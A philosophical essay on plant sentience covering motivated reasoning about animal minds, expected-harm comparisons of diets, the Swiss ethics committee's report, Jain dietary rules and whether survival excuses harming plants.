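Singer could give up oysters easily. Someone whose livelihood or favourite meal is at stake has a stronger motive to reach a particular conclusion, and psychologists have tested whether such motives affect how people use evidence.

In 2016 Jared Piazza and Steve Loughnan published three studies of how people respond to information about animals' intelligence. In the first, people treated intelligence as an important reason for moral concern when they considered animals in the abstract. In the second, the researchers varied how intelligent they said a pig, a tapir or an invented creature was. Describing the animal as more intelligent raised the moral standing people gave the tapir and the invented creature, but not the pig. Piazza and Loughnan concluded that people disregard such information when it concerns an animal they eat.

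Part of this has a more innocent explanation. Many people have already heard that pigs are clever, so hearing it again should change their views less than learning the same about tapirs. Birch warns against treating intelligence as a sign of sentience, and a sentientist who cares only about suffering has no reason to raise a pig's standing because it can solve puzzles. She would think the mistake was raising the tapir's standing, not failing to raise the pig's. It is still suspicious that people applied the standard of intelligence to animals they don't eat but dropped it for pigs, which they do eat.

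In an earlier experiment from 2011, Boyka Bratanova, Loughnan and Brock Bastian avoided the problem of prior knowledge by asking people about a tree kangaroo from Papua New Guinea, which few of them would have known anything about. Those who read that local people ate it judged it less capable of suffering, and it made little difference whether they also read that people killed it. Whether people eat an animal is no evidence about its nervous system, so these participants had changed their factual premise to suit other people's practice.

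In 2023, Stefan Leach and colleagues tried to measure how far people should have changed their minds, which neither experiment does. In four studies, they gave people clues about animals' minds that were informative but not fully reliable, and compared their resulting beliefs with those Bayes' rule required. On average, people were too sceptical about animal sentience.

Someone who starts at a probability of 0.50 and receives a clue with a likelihood ratio of 3 should move to 0.75. If she moves only to 0.65, she has treated the clue as though its ratio were about 1.9. People are similarly cautious about subjects other than animals. In the 1960s the psychologist Ward Edwards found that they change their minds too little when they guess, from a few draws, which bag of poker chips they are drawing from. A bias against animal minds would have to involve more than this general caution, such as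 a weaker response to clues in favour of a mind than to equally strong clues against one.

Even a clear bias would not settle what anyone should believe about plants. If people respond too little to good evidence that pigs or crabs feel, they should respond more. But most of the plant experiments have likelihood ratios close to 1, so ignoring them is hardly a mistake. The experiments on people are more useful for checking one's motives. When a lettuce-eater reads a plant study, she could ask whether she would find it convincing if it were about a plant that nobody ate or mowed.

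### Why famous mistakes don't give an error rate

Experts said that babies felt nothing, doctors presumed the same of the patient Bainbridge, and for a long time the law did not cover crabs. Even if people were wrong each time, it may not follow that they are probably wrong about plants too.

But people remember the babies and Bainbridge *because* the denials turned out to be wrong. Suppose that people have denied feeling to 1,000 kinds of thing, and that a historian looks for three striking errors. She will find them whether people were wrong about 10 of the 1,000 or about 500. Since her three cases are about equally likely either way, they are almost no evidence of how often such denials are wrong.

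People are also less likely to record correct denials of sentience. A patient wrongly presumed unconscious may later describe the pain, but one who felt nothing has no pain to report. Sceptics were right that Backster's plants didn't react to dying shrimps, but few people would include that in a history of moral progress.

The earlier view that crabs don't feel pain doesn't belong on the list of proven errors, because nobody has established that they do. Parliament passed the 2022 Act because the evidence had become good enough to justify some caution, so the Act is not proof that the earlier view was false.

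The same problem weakens Sebo's claim that past generations wrongly excluded beings more often than they wrongly included them, and Birch's claim that decision makers have often been too sure that a being felt nothing. Both claims bear on how cautious to be, and both may well be true, but the cases don't show how often such mistakes happen. They do show how confident people can go wrong, for example by relying on a test that a paralysed baby was bound to fail.

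Finding that out requires a sample that researchers choose before they know the answers, which is partly possible for unresponsive patients. In 2024 Yelena Bodien and colleagues reported on 241 patients with brain injuries who showed no visible response to commands. The researchers asked them to imagine an activity, such as playing tennis, and recorded their brain activity. Sixty of them (25%) showed signs of following the instruction. The sample wasn't random, since the patients came from specialised centres, and a patient who couldn't follow the instruction might still have felt pain. But the study gives a rough estimate of how often unresponsive patients are wrongly judged to be unaware, which Bainbridge's story could not.

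The researchers could interpret those recordings because they knew what happens in the brains of healthy people who follow the same instruction. There is no such comparison for plants, because no plant has ever reported what it felt.

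## What plant sentience would change about food and farming

People who give up meat for the sake of animals often hear that plants may feel pain too, so avoiding meat makes no moral difference. Abolitionist Approach's *The Real Reason For Interest in Plant Sentience* (2021) sums up the thought as "your salad involved killing sentient beings so go ahead and enjoy that steak". It argues that people who say this have no sincere interest in plants and only want to go on using animals. That may be true of many of them, but a bad motive doesn't make an argument wrong. Spelled out, the argument is:

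1. Plants may feel pain.
2. If they do, growing and eating them may hurt them.
3. So vegans and meat-eaters alike may be hurting beings that can feel.
4. So there is no moral difference between their diets.

The first step is true if "may" means only that nobody has ruled out the possibility, but experiments on plants give the lettuce-eater little reason to change her credence of 0.02. The second step requires plants to have pleasant or unpleasant feelings. The philosopher Josh Milburn points out that a plant might have only neutral sensations, such as lighter and darker or wetter and drier, and that harvesting such a plant could not hurt it.

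Even if the first three steps are true, the fourth doesn't follow. A driver who keeps to the speed limit might still hit someone, but that doesn't justify speeding. The diets would be morally equal only if they caused about the same amount of harm. Milburn thinks that if plants could suffer, veganism would probably still be the ethical choice because it would cause the least harm. Whether he is right depends on how farms produce food.

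### How many plants a meal uses

Farm animals use most of the energy in the plants they eat to stay alive, move around and grow parts that nobody eats. In *Energy and protein feed-to-food conversion efficiencies in the US*, Shepon, Eshel and colleagues (2016) calculated what share of feed calories ends up as calories that people eat.

| Food | Share of feed calories that people eat | Plant calories needed for 100 calories of food |
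|---|---|---|
| Beef | 2.9% | about 3,400 |
| Pork | 9% | about 1,100 |
| Chicken and other poultry | 13% | about 770 |
| Eggs and dairy | 17% | about 590 |
| Crops eaten directly | – | 100 |

The estimates are rough, and the chicken figure could reasonably be anywhere from about 590 to 1,100. The animal figures also allow for food that people throw away, while the 100 for crops doesn't. If people wasted a third of their crops, they would need 150 calories of crops to eat 100, which is still far below the figure for any animal product.

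Eating chicken takes nearly eight times as much plant food as eating crops directly, and it also harms the chicken, so someone worried about plants has an additional reason to avoid it. Worldwide, nearly 40% of the calories that croplands produced in 2020 went to livestock, according to Project Drawdown's *Only half of calories produced on croplands are available for human consumption*.

Calories are only a stand-in for harm, though. A calorie of hay and a calorie of lentils may come from very different numbers of plants, and farmers treat those plants differently. Wheat, lentils and dried beans have usually died back by the time farmers harvest them, whereas farmers cut hay while it is green. If killing a living plant is what harms it, a bowl of lentils may do less harm than a lettuce. (Each lentil contains a living embryo, so someone who thought that seeds could feel would disagree.)

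### Grazing and deaths in the fields

Beef is the least efficient food in the table but the hardest case for the least-harm reply. Shepon and colleagues found that pasture and roughage, such as hay, supply half of the feed calories in the United States, and that almost all of this goes to beef cattle. Much pasture is on land that couldn't grow most other foods. Grass also usually survives grazing.

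Suppose a cow eats nothing but living grass. It takes about 34 calories of grass to make one calorie of beef, so the beef harms plants less than crops do if grazing a calorie of grass does less than 1/34 of the harm of growing and harvesting a calorie of crops. Nobody knows whether it does. The beef would do far less harm than crops if plants mind dying but not losing leaves, and far more if every bite hurts them.

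The cow's own death also counts. A cow yields roughly 500,000 calories of beef and a wheat plant roughly 10 calories of grain, so one cow replaces about 50,000 wheat plants. With a credence of 0.02 that wheat can feel, the expected harm to those plants equals the harm to 1,000 plants that certainly feel. Even if grazing does no harm, killing the cow is worse than harvesting the wheat unless each of those 1,000 plants suffers more than a thousandth as much as the cow. It isn't absurd to think they might, so a person who believes plants might suffer intensely can't dismiss grass-fed beef by citing feed conversion alone.

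She can say that it wouldn't work for everyone. Ritchie's *If the world adopted a plant-based diet* (2021) reports research suggesting that this switch would cut farmland by 75%, from about 4 billion hectares to 1 billion, partly by freeing land that animals now graze. Expanding farmland is also the leading cause of deforestation, and clearing forest for pasture kills a great many plants. Oxford Martin School's *Beef and dairy drive 41% of biodiversity damage linked to global farmland* (2026) also links cattle farming to biodiversity loss. The case for grazing is therefore strongest on existing grassland that can't grow crops.

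Growing crops kills animals too. In Myanmar, people caught and killed about 2.6 million rats in three months to protect rice (Bobier, 2022, *Is a vegetarian diet morally safe?*). Pesticide runoff kills fish, and irrigation dams can drive away water birds.

In 2003 Steven Davis used such deaths to argue that people should eat large grazing animals as well as plants. He assumed that growing crops kills 15 field animals per hectare each year and that pasture kills 7.5. At those rates, using all US cropland for crops would kill 1.8 billion animals a year, and turning half of it into pasture would reduce this to 1.35 billion. Gaverick Matheny replied that the two systems wouldn't feed the same number of people. He estimated that grass-fed beef needs ten times as much land as soy and maize to produce the same amount of protein. At Davis's death rates, producing the beef would therefore kill 75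 field animals for every 15 killed by growing the same amount of protein as crops.

The death rates are guesses, and Bobier quotes two philosophers who think a meaningful estimate of all the harms of crop farming is "all but impossible". But raising animals on harvested feed also causes those harms, because the feed is itself a crop. Jarvis-Campbell (2025), in *Is Veganism Not Good Enough?*, asks whether industrial crop farming also causes unnecessary harm. If it does, vegans have a reason to care how farmers grow their lentils, though this wouldn't justify buying factory-farmed chicken instead.

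### Bobier's argument for some animal protein

Bobier accepts that factory farming is seriously wrong if animals matter a great deal. His target is the claim that a person who is unsure about animals should play safe by becoming a vegetarian. He argues that she has another option, a diet of plants plus some unusual animal protein, such as roadkill, meat that restaurants have discarded, meat grown from cells, oysters or insects. The argument goes roughly as follows:

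1. Both the vegetarian diet and the mixed diet may harm animals, and nobody can say with confidence which harms them more.
2. So uncertainty about animals doesn't favour either diet.
3. Plants may matter morally too, perhaps about as much as insects do.
4. The mixed diet uses fewer plants.
5. So uncertainty about plants and animals together favours the mixed diet, "however slightly".

The step from the first claim to the second is weak, because not knowing which diet harms animals more is different from knowing that both harm them equally. A very small concern for plants can break an exact tie, but it will rarely outweigh even a modest difference in expected harm to animals. The mixed diet also includes foods with very different risks, so it helps to consider them separately.

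Roadkill supports his conclusion, because the animal is already dead and eating it saves some plants. Discarded meat does too, as long as taking it doesn't lead anyone to buy more. But there isn't much of either, and some philosophers think that eating roadkill disrespects the animal.

Insects are a much worse choice. They have brains, although Bobier groups them with bivalves (oysters, mussels and their relatives) as animals that lack them. Birch counts all adult insects as sentience candidates. Suppose 100 calories requires either 100 crickets or 10 wheat plants, and the lettuce-eater's credence in sentience is 0.20 for crickets and 0.02 for wheat. She should expect 20 sentient deaths from the crickets and 0.2 from the wheat. The wheat is worse only if a sentient wheat plant suffers more than 100 times as much as a sentient cricket. Even if she gave plants and insects the same probability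 of sentience and the same capacity to suffer, the crickets would be worse because more of them die for the same calories, and farmed crickets usually eat crops as well.

The comparison with oysters is closer. A dozen provide roughly 100 calories, and they filter their food from the water, so nobody has to harvest crops to feed them. If she gives both oysters and wheat a 0.02 probability of being sentient, she should expect 0.24 sentient deaths from the oysters and 0.2 from the wheat. Oysters have nerve cells and wheat doesn't, which is some reason to give oysters a higher probability. But these numbers are so small and uncertain that she can't be confident either way, and choosing the oysters wouldn't be an obvious mistake.

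Bobier's argument therefore gives her a reason to eat a deer killed by a car, and perhaps permits her to eat some oysters. It doesn't help someone who wants to use plant sentience to defend eating an ordinary steak, and Bobier doesn't offer it for that purpose.

### What would hurt a plant?

All these comparisons assume that farming would be bad for a plant that could feel. Different guesses about *what* would be bad for it lead to different advice:

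- **Cutting** sets off alarm signals in many plants, but losing a leaf might matter little to a grass that soon grows it back.
- **Uprooting** doesn't kill a plant at once. A lettuce or a carrot stays alive for days after harvest, so if it can suffer, the worst part might come in the fridge or the pan.
- **Drought** can last for weeks. Some growers deliberately give grapes or tomatoes too little water to improve the flavour, and this might hurt a plant far more than a quick harvest.
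- **Picking ripe fruit** may be harmless, because many plants spread their seeds by having animals eat the fruit. But the same growers prune their trees, so even a diet of apples would involve cutting.

Precautions are hard to design without knowing which of these guesses is right. A law requiring growers to keep crops well watered would help if drought hurts plants, but would otherwise waste water. Chilling lettuces straight after harvest might shorten their suffering or prolong it. Terrill and Veit (2024), in *Better to be a Pig Dissatisfied than a Plant Satisfied*, add that plants might tolerate a lot of damage before anything hurt, or have ways of numbing pain.

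If people used fewer plants, they would do less harm through cutting, uprooting and drought, but plants as a whole might suffer just as much as before. If 3 billion hectares of farmland went back to forest and wild grassland, insects and deer would eat the plants there, and some summers would be dry. Using fewer plants would therefore satisfy someone who thinks her duty is to avoid *causing* harm, but we can't yet tell whether it would reduce the total suffering in the world.

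Avoiding waste is the easiest step to defend. A household that throws away half its lettuces buys twice as many as it needs. If farming is more likely to be bad for a sentient plant than good, buying fewer lettuces reduces the expected harm and saves money.

### The Swiss committee

The Swiss constitution requires people to take account of the dignity of living beings, including plants. The Swiss government's Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology tried to work out what this means for plants. Its 2008 report, *The dignity of living beings with regard to plants*, sets out where members agreed and disagreed, but doesn't give vote counts.

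Just under half of the members doubted that plants are sentient. A small group thought it probable, and an equally small group thought that nobody could tell from current knowledge. The smallest group thought that nobody could ever tell. Most members did not rule out plant sentience and considered the possibility morally relevant.

But a clear majority of members were biocentrists, who think living things matter because they are alive. Only a small minority thought a being has to be sentient to matter for its own sake, so sentience wasn't the main reason members wanted to protect plants.

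| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Do individual plants matter for their own sake? | Yes | No |
| May an owner treat a plant entirely as she likes? | No | Yes, if it is her property |
| Does using a plant need as strong a reason as using a vertebrate? | No, a weaker reason is enough | It depends on the case |
| Is it wrong to patent plants? | That is a question about society, not about the plants' own sake | Yes, it violates their dignity |

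The majority also thought that people may do whatever their own survival requires, as long as their actions are appropriate and they take precautions. It accepted genetic modification if the plants could still reproduce and adapt.

All the ECNH's members agreed that people shouldn't harm plants arbitrarily, meaning without a rational reason. Their example was a farmer who mows grass for his animals and then, on the way home, slices the heads off wildflowers for no reason. Most members thought he had done something bad to the flowers, while others objected only to the attitude he showed. The rule rules out little, because almost everyone who cuts a plant has some reason, such as wanting a short lawn. The ECNH admits that it remained unclear whether the rule led to any concrete guidance.

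### Giving plants a smaller weight

Terrill and Veit propose in the *Journal of Agricultural and Environmental Ethics* that plants could matter, but less than animals. They assume that sentience comes in degrees, that plants may have a faint and simple form of it, which they call "quasi-sentience", and that a being's moral status rises with its degree of sentience. If so, plants may have "partial moral status". People would then have some duties to plants, but animals' interests would usually outweigh them. Terrill and Veit agree with Milburn that veganism remains the best option, other things being equal.

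Partial status is how much a plant would count if it did feel something, so the lettuce-eater should multiply it by her credence of 0.02. Suppose a quasi-sentient plant counts for a millionth as much as a pig. At that credence, it would take 50 million plants to match one pig. If the plant counts for a thousandth as much, it would take 50,000, the number of wheat plants that replaced the cow.

No experiment supports either weight. Terrill and Veit suggest a value low enough that even many plants would "lose" to a few animals, though they accept that a whole forest could outweigh one pig. That is a sensible guess for now, but it can't be used to prove that animals come first, because they chose the value to get that result.

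Their definition of sentience is another problem. They use the broad sense, so a plant with only neutral sensations would be quasi-sentient. But a sentientist who ties moral standing to suffering and enjoyment would say that this plant has no interests to protect. To have partial status, a plant must be able to feel at least faintly good or bad.

A plant could also have a smaller moral weight that doesn't depend on feeling. In *Towards a Philosophic Appraisal of Plants*, Acampora places plants above stones and below animals because they are organised to keep themselves alive. He calls this status "proto-considerability". It would give people some reason to spare a plant whatever the experiments find, but no way to tell how strong that reason is.

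### Jain rules about plants

Jains have ranked harms in this way for many centuries. Jainism, an Indian religion whose central rule is not to harm living beings, teaches that plants are living beings and can feel. One of its main texts, the *Tattvartha Sutra*, classes beings by how many senses they have. In this scheme, plants have only touch, worms have two senses, ants three, bees four, and humans and many other animals five.

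Jains believe that harming a being is worse the more senses it has. Ordinary Jains try not to harm any being with two or more senses, so they don't eat meat, fish or eggs. They may eat plants but should limit the damage. Many avoid potatoes, onions, carrots and other root vegetables, because pulling one up kills the whole plant and small creatures in the soil, and because they believe the roots contain countless souls. Some give up green vegetables on certain days of the month. Monks and nuns follow stricter rules and don't pick plants or cook. They accept small amounts of food that other people have prepared for themselves.

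Jains believe that plants feel, and they are among the world's strictest vegetarians. Their example is a good answer to the claim that anyone who believed this would have no reason to avoid meat. The tradition isn't evidence that plants feel, and its ranking of living things by number of senses is a poor way to measure suffering, since a person born blind can suffer as much as anyone else. But it shows that people can take harm to plants seriously, go on eating, and treat some harms as much worse than others.

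### From a low credence to a high one

Suppose that using 100 calories of crops causes 1 unit of harm to plants if they are sentient, and that all animal feed is crops. The table gives the expected harm to plants from 100 calories of each food. It leaves out the harm to the animals.

| Credence in plant sentience | Beans | Chicken | Beef |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 2.3 | 10 |
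| 0.90 | 0.90 | 6.9 | 31 |

The beans do the least harm in every row, and their advantage over the chicken grows as plant sentience becomes more probable. So if the lettuce-eater learned that plants probably feel, she would have a stronger reason to avoid meat from animals that eat crops. Only grazing animals and a few unusual foods could reverse this ranking.

What else she should do depends on how much she would have to give up. Suppose a stew of root vegetables would do plants 5 units of harm if they could feel, and a fruit dish would do none. Suppose also that she would enjoy the fruit dish half a unit less. The break-even credence that plants can feel is then 0.10, so she should choose the fruit dish if her own credence is higher.

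If the probability that plants are sentient is 0.02, she can eat the stew. She should try not to waste food or destroy plants for no reason, but she doesn't need to change her diet.

At 0.30, she should choose the fruit. Lawns and cut flowers would become hard to justify, and governments would have good reason to fund research into what hurts plants.

At a credence of 0.90, she should accept up to 4.5 units of trouble to avoid the stew. Farming would need rules about harvesting and watering, much as it has rules about slaughter. Growing crops to make fuel would need a strong justification. People might also know more by then about what these rules should require, because evidence good enough to raise the credence that far would probably include some information about what plants seek out and avoid.

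### A duty nobody could survive by obeying

Whether plants feel doesn't depend on how inconvenient it would be for humans, so two objections don't bear on the question. People sometimes argue that plants can't matter morally because, if they did, everyone would have to starve. ECNH notes a milder version, that human life would become too demanding if people had to justify what they do to plants.

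The argument also assumes that any being that matters has an absolute right not to be eaten. The lettuce-eater's principle was that causing suffering is wrong *unless there is a good enough reason for it*, and staying alive is a very good reason. Acampora reports a similar view from the philosopher Matthew Hall, who thinks people owe plants moral consideration. Hall would let people use plants but forbid waste through overconsumption, and he does not call for an end to farming.

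It is harder to say why survival is a good enough reason to eat sentient plants. Philosophers often hold that people can't have a duty to do the impossible, but that wouldn't cancel a duty not to eat plants, because starving is possible. Survival also doesn't always excuse killing. In English law, a person who commits murder under threat of death is still guilty of murder.

A person who eats 2,500 calories a day for 70 years consumes about 64 million calories, or the grain of 6.4 million wheat plants. At a credence of 0.02 that wheat plants can feel, the expected harm equals the harm to 128,000 plants that certainly feel. Someone who simply adds up expected harm would conclude that she should starve if the harm to each of those plants exceeded 1/128,000 of the harm that starving would do to her.

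She could reply that her death might not help, because other animals would eat whatever grew in place of her wheat. She could also hold that people may give their own lives extra weight. Most people already believe this, and don't think anyone has to donate both kidneys, even if doing so might save two strangers. This permission covers only what she needs to live, not keeping a lawn or fattening a chicken.

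Albert Schweitzer, whose view ECNH describes, thought that people can't escape the conflict in this way. He believed that all life deserved protection, so anyone who destroys life to live faces a tragic dilemma. He concluded that people should treat nature with restraint, not that they should starve. On his view, a plant still has a claim to protection when someone is hungry, and that person always has a reason to look for ways of eating that destroy less.

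That reason would matter more if people had another choice. *Plant Sentience and the Precautionary Principle* observes that cats must eat flesh to stay healthy, while humans can choose between animals and plants but can't yet avoid both. If a completely synthetic diet became healthy and affordable, someone who thought that plants probably suffer could no longer defend eating lettuce by saying that she has to eat something.
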